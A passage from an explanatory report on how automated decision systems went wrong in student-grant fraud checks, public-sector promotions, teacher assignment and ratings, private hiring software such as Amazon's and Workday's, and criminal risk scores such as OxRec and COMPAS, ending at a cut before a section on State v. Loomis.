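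A hypothetical example shows how neutral criteria can do this and also produce results that seem to justify them. Suppose 2% of students in each of two groups misuse the grant, and students who fit the profile are no more likely to misuse it than those who don't. The profile fits 30% of students in the first group and 10% in the second, and the agency checks only those students, but all of them. Honest students in the first group are then three times as likely to be checked. The agency catches 0.6% of the first group and 0.2% of the second misusing the grant, so misuse appears three times as common in the first group, even though the true rates are the same.

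Algorithm Audit described DUO's profile as simple and effective, but the data protection authority found no objective justification for the profile's criteria. The authority concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and therefore unlawful.

### From exposure to repayment

The checks became news in June 2023 after an investigation by NOS op 3 and Investico. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told the Tweede Kamer (2024) that the government had immediately ordered DUO to stop using the risk model. By then DUO had kept using the model for more than two years after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the cabinet.

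Dijkgraaf commissioned an outside investigation, published as PwC's *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs*. Based on its findings, he announced on 1 March 2024 that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In its response, *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) also accepted that it and DUO had designed the process without a proper basis, maintained it poorly and been too slow to respond to concerns, and the cabinet apologised.

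Later research using national statistics on students' migration background found bias against students with a non-European background throughout the process. In answers to parliament, Dijkgraaf (2024) explained that "bias" meant a significant difference in make-up between the selected students and all students receiving the grant. It did not imply that DUO or its staff had deliberately targeted anyone. Intent matters for blame, but an unjustified home visit affected an honest student in the same way whether or not the bias was deliberate.

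In November 2024 the cabinet decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that DUO had imposed through these checks between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* reports that the government set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students, or roughly €6,000 each. Some of these students may really have been living with their parents, but reversing every case spared honest students from having to prove where they had lived up to 12 years earlier.

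DUO began the repayments in September 2025. In April 2026, the Ministerie van OCW (2026) acknowledged that the discrimination could have caused wrongly suspected students financial and non-financial harm beyond the money DUO was returning.

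## How do automated hiring and staffing decisions go wrong?

Employers use automated systems to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss and where to post staff. The strongest evidence of failure comes from public employment, because public employees can often demand a review or challenge a staffing decision in court. Applicants to private employers rarely can, and the largest lawsuit on their behalf has not yet produced a ruling on whether the software discriminated.

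### Promotions at Services Australia

In December 2020 Services Australia, the benefits agency, advertised jobs at two grades and received about 18,000 applications. It wanted a faster method that used less staff time, so it outsourced the selection and tried a fully online process with AI-assisted and automated techniques. No selection panel narrowed the field or interviewed anyone. This account comes from the *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) of the Merit Protection Commissioner, an independent official who reviews employment decisions in the federal public service.

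Candidates took a series of online assessments, including psychometric tests, questionnaires and recorded video answers. They had to reach a benchmark in each assessment to move on to the next, so a strong candidate who narrowly missed one benchmark could not make up for it later. The rating in the last assessment determined who entered the pools the agency used to fill its vacancies.

From August 2021 the agency promoted 747 public servants from these pools. Colleagues who missed out could ask a committee of three independent members to review a promotion. The committee compares the challengers with the person promoted, using the job requirements, referee reports and statements from each of them. It can overturn the promotion only if a challenger has more merit.

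| Promotions reviewed in 2021–22 | Reviewed | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia's automated round | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| All other recruitment | 154 | 1 | 0.6% |

In 2024–25 the committees overturned 3% of the promotions they reviewed, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS*, up from 0.66% the year before. The automated round was therefore unusually bad, although the committees upheld 104 of its 115 promotions.

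Employees chose which promotions to challenge, so the 9.6% is not an error rate for all 747. It also omits most of the people the process could have wronged. Outside applicants could not ask for a review, and public servants could do so only if they were below a certain grade and another public servant had won the job.

Linda Waugh, the Commissioner at the time, concluded that the process had not always selected the best candidates. She discussed the design of the whole process with the agency, including whether the tests measured qualities the jobs required and how the agency judged overall suitability. Rebekah Fawcett, a public-sector union official, later told a parliamentary committee that the system had ruled out proven workers because their answers lacked the words the algorithm searched for. If so, the software measured vocabulary instead of ability, but the overturned promotions do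 not confirm her explanation.

Services Australia reviewed its recruitment and changed the process for later rounds. Waugh advised agencies trying such a method for the first time to consider running a second selection process alongside it and comparing the results. This would have tested the method and could have exposed the problem before anyone was promoted. By 2022 the method was no longer rare. Riotact (2022) reports that 15 of 66 agencies surveyed had used AI-assisted and automated recruitment tools in the previous year.

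### Italian teachers sent to the wrong posts

After a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts around the country. Teachers complained that it had ignored their stated preferences and sent them to distant provinces, while lower-ranked colleagues got better posts. The ministry could not give them an intelligible reason.

The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers in judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019. The judges approved of automating large, standardised procedures, which can make them faster and more consistent. But they held that the rule inside the software is still an administrative rule and must meet the same legal standards as any other. The ministry had to be able to explain who had written the algorithm, how they had developed it, what priorities it applied and which data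 it used. If it published a technical formula, it also had to explain the legal rule behind it in terms that teachers and judges could follow.

The court held that being unable to understand how the ministry had assigned the posts was reason enough to invalidate the procedure, so the teachers did not have to find the faulty line of code. This put the burden of explaining the assignments on the ministry, which was better placed to do so.

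In three further judgments that December, numbers 8472 to 8474, the Council of State held that a human must be able to check an automated decision and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It also held that a company supplying software to a public body cannot use commercial confidentiality to avoid this duty to explain. The rulings do not establish how many teachers the algorithm misplaced, or whether the cause was a programming error or a badly designed rule.

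### Houston's secret teacher ratings

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a value-added model, a statistical model that estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. In its simplest form, the model predicts each pupil's score from earlier tests and averages the differences:

*V* = average of (actual score − predicted score)

If a teacher's pupils score three points above their predicted scores on average, the teacher's rating, *V*, is +3. The model that Houston's school district bought from the software company SAS was far more complicated and used data on many other pupils and teachers. SAS treated its formula and code as trade secrets. The district relied on the ratings when it decided whose contracts to end, but did not check the calculations itself.

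The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The union's expert could not reproduce the scores with the access SAS allowed. Smith noted that anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and teachers had no meaningful way to find out. Even a proven mistake was hard to fix, because the model calculated scores together and correcting one teacher's could change others'.

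Smith held that the union's claim of unfair procedure could go to trial because teachers could not check their scores. The ruling did not depend on proof that the scores were wrong, and he rejected the union's separate argument that the ratings were too unreliable to have any rational basis. The district settled that October, agreeing not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test the scores.

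The case also shows how a court can handle a vendor's secret formula, a problem that recurs with risk scores in sentencing. Smith reasoned that if a public employer's use of a secret formula denies people a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop the employer from using it that way, while the company can keep the formula secret. He therefore did not order SAS to publish its code.

### Amazon's experimental résumé model

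The best-known private example is Amazon's software for rating job applicants, which never became an official case. In October 2018 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported, from interviews with five people familiar with the project, that Amazon had begun building the software in 2014 to give applicants one to five stars. Its engineers trained models on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men.

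By 2015 the team had realised that the software did not rate candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". These terms were proxies for sex, so the software could disadvantage women even without data on applicants' sex.

Amazon's engineers made its hiring software treat certain gendered terms as neutral, but they could not rule out bias from other terms. A model can also learn from sports, career breaks or a writing style more common among men, and deleting the obvious words leaves these patterns in place. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

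The Amazon case is good evidence that a model trained on past hiring can learn to disadvantage women, but it is unclear whether anyone was denied a job because of the model. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. No public inquiry examined the records.

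### The claim that Workday acts for employers

Workday sells software for human resources and other business functions to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies using its platform and that all of them rejected him, often very quickly. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that Workday became the employers' agent when they handed part of their hiring to its software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact to continue (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Disparate impact does not require intent and is the close American equivalent of indirect discrimination, the finding in the Dutch student-grant checks.

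Lin distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a company selling spreadsheets. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company would not be the employer's agent. Mobley alleges that Workday's software itself recommends some candidates and rejects others. Lin found this allegation a plausible basis for the claim, but she has not found that it is true.

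One difficulty with treating Workday as an employer's agent is that an agent normally works under someone else's control, but employers cannot inspect how Workday's software scores people. Chang, who favours holding vendors liable, replies that the law requires only a right of control. An employer keeps that right if it can switch off a feature, audit the results or end the contract.

It is harder to decide whether a vendor is an agent when its tool only recommends candidates. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. This test is sensible, but applying it requires evidence of what recruiters did at each employer. That requirement supports Workday's argument that the claims do not belong in a single case.

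Workday says its customers make all hiring decisions. "Workday's AI recruiting tools don't make hiring decisions," it said in a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Mobley's complaint quotes a claim on Workday's website that the software can reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". The contrast resembles the one Narayanan described between vendors' sales promises and their fine print. But marketing copy is weak evidence of how the software treated any particular applicant.

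### How many applicants, and what evidence?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), allowed people aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination claim against Workday if they had applied through its platform since 24 September 2020 and its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. One disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The legal test at this stage is lenient, and the order mainly let the plaintiffs notify others who might be eligible to join.

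Reports on the size of the Workday case mix up three figures. Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, but one person can submit hundreds, and many employers had not switched on the AI features. Just over 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked to represent wider groups of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday says these groups would include millions of people.

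The plaintiffs' expert reports that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and rejections of women by more than 15, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Chance alone would almost never produce such results. But the number of standard deviations depends on sample size as well as the size of the gap, so a small gap can produce a high number in a very large sample. In a hypothetical comparison of two groups of a million applicants, rejection rates of 90% and 89.2% would differ by about 18 standard deviations. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the rates would have to be about 90% and 81% to produce the same result. Neither result would establish whether the software, the recruiters or differences in qualifications had caused the gap.

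The plaintiffs also cite rejections sent at night and at weekends as signs that no human had read the application. The timing is suggestive, but an employer can also automate rejections with a simple rule, such as requiring a licence, or schedule emails to go out later.

Workday answered on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. It asked Judge Lin to refuse the wider groups and break up the age group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and that the data contained no ages for the expert to analyse.

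Workday also said that 112 of the employers to which the plaintiffs had applied had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from both groups. This makes a long run of rejections weaker evidence that the software is biased. It doesn't show that the software is unbiased, because most applications fail anyway. If a tool raised an applicant's chance of rejection from 95% to 98%, the applicant would barely notice, but the number of successful applications would fall by more than half.

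Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the results of its bias tests, but a magistrate judge denied the request on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Outsiders therefore cannot check the company's assurance against the test results, though the ruling does not imply that the tests found bias.

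Other rulings in 2026 went largely against Workday. In June Lin let claims under California law proceed. HR Dive reports that she also revived a disability claim by a woman with asthma who had survived cancer. The woman alleges that the software screened her out using patterns associated with medical leave and treatment, which would make those patterns a proxy for disability. Lin had also ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends.

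Lin will hear arguments about both groups on 9 March 2027. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that if she breaks up the age group, Workday wants the claims of those who joined dismissed, leaving them free to sue individually. Few are likely to sue over one lost job, because an expert analysis of the software would cost far more than most could hope to recover. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

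### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to expose such problems without waiting for lawsuits. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

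The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It requires calculations for sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so a compliant audit could miss the age discrimination alleged against Workday.

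To test compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the rules cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, which each employer assesses for itself. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing has nothing to disclose or is hiding something.

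In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department.

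The 17 cases show that a low number of complaints is poor evidence that hiring tools work well. Even a company that broke the disclosure rules was unlikely to be caught, and unfair scoring is harder to see than a missing web page. The cases concern missing audits and notices, so they can't be used to estimate how many tools discriminated.

### Why rejected applicants rarely complain

Rejected job applicants are less likely to notice a faulty automated decision than people who receive a false welfare debt, which shows them that something has happened and roughly how much it cost. Applicants usually know only that someone else got the job, as happens with most applications. Experts cited in a Reuters report, published by Boursorama as *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, suggest that few people have sued over automated hiring tools partly because many applicants do not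 know that employers use them.

Australian public servants could challenge promotion decisions more easily than private applicants can challenge hiring decisions. The government published the names of the people promoted, colleagues had 14 days to ask for a review, and a committee could then compare the candidates without anyone having to prove a fault in the software. Eleven successful challenges in one round were enough to reveal a pattern. A private employer normally doesn't publish the names of the people it selects, and no ombudsman or merit commissioner examines its choices.

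Even a lawsuit may leave hiring software unexamined. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent cases which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

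## How do risk scores mislead courts and probation services?

In Dutch criminal cases, probation staff include a risk score in their reports to the prosecutor and the judge. From 2018 to February 2026, most of these scores came from OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, a statistical model that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Staff used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published in February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported that the probation service had never applied the tool correctly.

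Three organisations share probation work in the Netherlands. They advise on whether conditions such as treatment or a location ban could reduce the risk of a new offence, and the judge decides the sentence. Staff had to use OxRec but could depart from its result if they gave reasons.

### How OxRec calculates a risk

The Dutch version has 13 inputs. Three concern the criminal case: the length of detention, whether the offence was violent, and any earlier conviction for violence. Seven describe the person's circumstances: sex, age, marital status, education, employment, income and a score for their neighbourhood. The other three are alcohol misuse, drug misuse and psychological problems.

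Each answer adds a weight to a total or subtracts one. When OxRec predicts violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. In this type of model, a Cox regression, the weights work as multipliers on the rate of reoffending. Drug misuse multiplies the rate by *e*^0.4117, or about 1.5, and being a woman multiplies it by *e*^−1.364, or about 0.26. A final formula turns the total into a percentage, and the software attaches a label:

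| Label | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 30% | Below 10% |
| Medium | 30% to 50% | 10% to 30% |
| High | Above 50% | Above 30% |

### Three faults in the software

The inspectorate examined the program code, its version history and the design documents, and found three faults that had been there since 2018.

In the most serious error, programmers had swapped the formulas for people who had been detained and people who had not, so the software overestimated the risk for those who had not been detained and underestimated it for those who had.

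The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because the formulas for detained and non-detained people were swapped, this group still got the correct formula, and repairing only the swap would have made their scores wrong. The probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's response to the inspectorate, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The response mentions other adjustments but does not specify whether they covered short detentions.

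The remaining fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse in predictions of general reoffending, meaning any new offence. The software used 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowers the multiplier from about 1.77 to 1.67. In a standard Cox model, a person whose risk should be 40% would come out at about 38%, so this fault mattered far less than the swap.

The service had also made errors in leaving out two of the tool's original inputs. It dropped migration background because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity. It then gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, the share of Swedish prisoners in the original data who had one, instead of recalculating the other weights. Severe mental illness, such as psychosis, was missing from the Dutch data used to test the tool, so the software treated everyone as not having it. People who did have such an illness got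 a lower score than the developers intended.

### How much difference the faults made

To estimate the effect, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did, including the effect of the two missing inputs.

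| Label from the service's software | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. Where it overestimated the risk, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent reoffending averaged about one point, because the swapped formulas for detained and non-detained people differ less for violence. The inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that mention OxRec, all referring to general reoffending, where the errors were larger.

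The simulation counted each combination of characteristics once, however rare, so the 21% figure is not a share of real cases, though politicians and officials have repeated it as if it were. A young man with a drug problem and a short detention may be a more common client of the probation service than a married woman with a high income and a long detention, but both had equal influence on the result. The true share of people with a wrong label could be higher or lower than 21%.

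Seena Fazel, who led the tool's development at Oxford, told NL Times that the inspectorate had overstated the problem. His team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. He also said that no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have a severe mental illness, so leaving it out should matter little overall. A simulation of plausible people is a better guide to the typical error than a list of all combinations. But the average difference can be small even when individual errors are large, especially if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In the inspectorate's results for general reoffending, they would cancel to a net underestimate of only about two points, even though one label in five was different. The rarity of severe mental illness also does not reduce the error for a suspect who has psychosis.

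The simulation measured how far the software departed from OxRec's design, not whether that design suited Dutch suspects. So a label that matched the intended one could still be a poor prediction.

### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

The developers estimated the weights from data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applied these weights to prisoners, to convicted people who had never been detained, and to suspects who had not yet been convicted.

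Before launch, the service asked the developers to validate the tool on Dutch data. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) followed 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation from 2011–2012 for two years.

One test of a risk score is whether it ranks people correctly. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. OxRec's AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands, where it ranked about 68 of every 100 such pairs correctly. A later study, *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023), found an AUC of 0.71 among 1,770 released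 prisoners.

The other is calibration, which is whether the predicted percentages match actual reoffending rates. If OxRec gives 100 people a 20% risk, about 20 of them should reoffend. The Dutch study found that OxRec greatly overestimated reoffending, so the developers scaled everyone's risk down by the same factor. This made the percentages right on average, but it could not improve the ranking because people stayed in the same order. The Swedish weights also stayed the same.

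Changed definitions may have contributed to the weaker ranking, because a weight estimated for one definition may not suit another. The Swedish and Dutch definitions differed for 11 of the 13 inputs. In Sweden, for example, a person counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch service also counted volunteers and people looking after their children.

The AUC of 0.68 is for the tool as the researchers ran it. The service never tested its own faulty software against actual reoffending, although since 2018 it had been collecting data it could have used for that test and for estimating new Dutch weights. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that nobody was clearly responsible for maintaining the tools and that there were too few software tests to catch the errors.

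### When "high risk" means different things

The service also uses three scoring tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate found no software faults in the tools' individual scores, but only one tool, STATIC-99R, had been validated in the Netherlands, using data from 1995 to 2002.

These tools show how a label can mislead even if the calculation is right. STATIC-99R's "high" category starts at a 19.6% risk of a new sexual offence, according to its developers, while OxRec classes a 19.6% risk of any new offence as "low". A lower threshold for sexual offences may be justified because they can do great harm. But the software for these three tools shows staff only points and a category, not a percentage, so a reader could easily assume that a "high-risk" man will probably commit another sexual offence, when about four in five men at the threshold would not.

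The three tools can also give staff conflicting results. The manuals explain how to combine the results, but the service's software doesn't do the calculation, so staff have to do it themselves.

### A public formula that staff could not see

OxRec's developers had published its weights and formulas, and *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, a validation study from Tajikistan, refers readers to a free online calculator. The probation service told courts when it had used the tool and what the result was. OxRec was also simple by the standards of machine learning, since each input either raises or lowers the predicted risk.

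The probation officers who used the tool could not see how it weighted each factor. When a suspect's score was high, they could not tell whether this was mainly because of age, drug use or neighbourhood, so they could not judge whether the score suited the person they had interviewed. The service also did not explain the tool well enough for them to recognise when it was less reliable. For example, an officer assessing someone with psychosis needed to know that the score did not take psychosis into account.

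Publishing the formula did not reveal the swap either, because the published formula was correct. Finding the fault required comparing the formula with the results of the service's software. OxRec's code had a clear published source, unlike the code of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, but for seven years nobody with access to both the formula and the software made an effective check.

The service's training material also encouraged staff to trust the score. In an internal podcast, the service told them to use both the tool and their own judgement, but added that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. In one example, it suggested that staff who thought a risk was medium could check whether OxRec's "low" score was only a point or two below the threshold, and adjust their view accordingly.

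Comparing professional judgement to a coin toss undermines the service's case for combining it with a risk score. The service cites research in which judgement together with a tool does better than judgement alone. If judgement were no better than a coin toss, adding it to the score would contribute nothing. OxRec, at 0.68, was itself closer to a coin toss than to certainty.

According to the government's Algorithm Register, OxRec's outcome does not guide the final assessment, but some of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed said they gave the score as much weight as their own assessment, or let it decide doubtful cases. The software prompted officers for their final judgement immediately after showing the score, which creates a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Officers' final judgements matched OxRec in 78% of cases. This does not prove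 over-reliance, since officers may have reached the same conclusion without the score.

### Neighbourhood and income as proxies

Dropping migration background did not stop ethnicity from affecting the OxRec score. People with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, so the neighbourhood score can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* reports that the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that using the tool could create or reinforce unequal treatment by race and social class.

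The service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity. The minister told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not origin. Neither addressed Van Dijck's point about proxies.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights lists both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use such inputs only under strict conditions, such as showing that they substantially improve the prediction, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The service had not tested its inputs against these conditions. It had argued that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, but this makes the input harder to justify, because an input with so little effect can hardly improve the prediction substantially.

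There is also a case for keeping such inputs. In answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026), the responsible minister confirmed that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically related to reoffending, and that ignoring them could make an estimate less realistic. She said the service would remove an input only if it led to unjustified discrimination. Comparing OxRec's accuracy with and without the two inputs would largely settle this, and the service could have done so at any time after 2020. The inspectorate did not measure whether people with a migration background received higher scores than they should have.

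### Suspension

The inspectorate warned the boards of the three probation organisations in July 2025, but they did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, staff would have used it about 25,000 more times in those seven months, though the swap had been repaired for part of that period. The government said in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) that the service needed time to prepare new working arrangements that would protect the quality of its advice. During the suspension, officers make their own structured assessment, and measures such as a check by a colleague replace the score. The service intends to bring OxRec back after making improvements.

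Nobody knows whether the faults changed anyone's sentence. The inspectorate did not examine how the scores affected probation advice or how prosecutors and judges used it. In its memo *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid acknowledged that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. It said the effect is impossible to reconstruct because each piece of advice rested on human judgement. The government also told parliament that it knew of no case in which someone had demonstrably received an unjustly harsher punishment because of an algorithm, but this is weak reassurance because nobody has traced the effect on individual cases.

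If the service kept the answers officers entered, it could recalculate the old scores and identify the people whose label was wrong. It could then replace the simulated 21% with a real number and tell people in prison or on probation that an error had affected their file. The recalculation would not show what an officer would have advised with the correct score.

### ProPublica's case against COMPAS

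The best-known dispute about risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial American tool. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted scores of 5 or above, rated medium or high, as predictions of reoffending.

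| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to receive a medium or high score, while white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones to have been scored as low risk.

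Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, based its response on the last row. Its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone. A judge does not yet know whether a flagged defendant will reoffend, and the chance of that was about 60% whatever the defendant's race. The researchers also reported that COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants about equally well.

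### Why both can be right

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the two findings are linked by arithmetic. For any group,

*FPR* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

- *FPR* is the false positive rate, here the share of non-reoffenders flagged.
- *p* is the base rate, here the share who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
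- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − *FNR*) reoffenders. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* people who do not reoffend. Dividing the total wrongly flagged by *N*(1 − *p*), the number who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 600 people. Half of the first group reoffend, compared with 30% of the second.

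| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 195 | 117 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 130 | 78 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 130 of 300, or 43% | 78 of 420, or 19% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The first group has a higher base rate of reoffending, so it has more flagged people, and the same share of them are flagged wrongly. It therefore has more wrongly flagged people among fewer people who do not reoffend.

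Flagging more people in the second group could equalise the false positive rates. If that group's rate rose to 43% and the tool still found 117 reoffenders, it would wrongly flag 182 people, and only 39% of those flagged would reoffend. A judge would then have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). No tool can satisfy all of these measures at once unless the base rates are equal or it predicts perfectly.

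Which measure should matter more depends on who needs it and what the score is used for, not on the arithmetic. Northpointe's measure is useful to a judge who has to interpret a score, while ProPublica's is useful to a defendant who would not have reoffended and wants to know how likely the system was to flag them anyway. A false positive does little harm if the flag leads to an offer of drug treatment. If it leads to detention, the false positive rate should count for much more, and a court might reasonably decide that a tool with such unequal rates should not influence detention decisions at all.

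### The later debate about COMPAS

ProPublica and Northpointe both used new criminal charges to measure reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, recorded reoffending rates exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a score can appear equally accurate for both while partly predicting police behavior as well as crime. The size of this effect can't be determined from either organization's figures.

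ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had applied the two-year limit inconsistently and kept too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting the mistake lowered the overall reoffending rate from about 45% to 36%. It also reduced the share of flagged people who reoffended, but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates behind ProPublica's main finding.

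Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time in the Broward data. A simple model using only age and number of previous convictions did as well, and so did the pooled guesses of people recruited online who read a short description of each defendant.

That seems to contradict the Dutch podcast, but the volunteers learned after each case whether they had been right, while Dutch probation officers often never find out whether someone reoffended. When Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment for *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), people who did not get this feedback did worse than the algorithms. This is a fair argument for giving officers a statistical tool, but the tool doesn't have to be secret or complicated.

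### What *State v. Loomis* allowed

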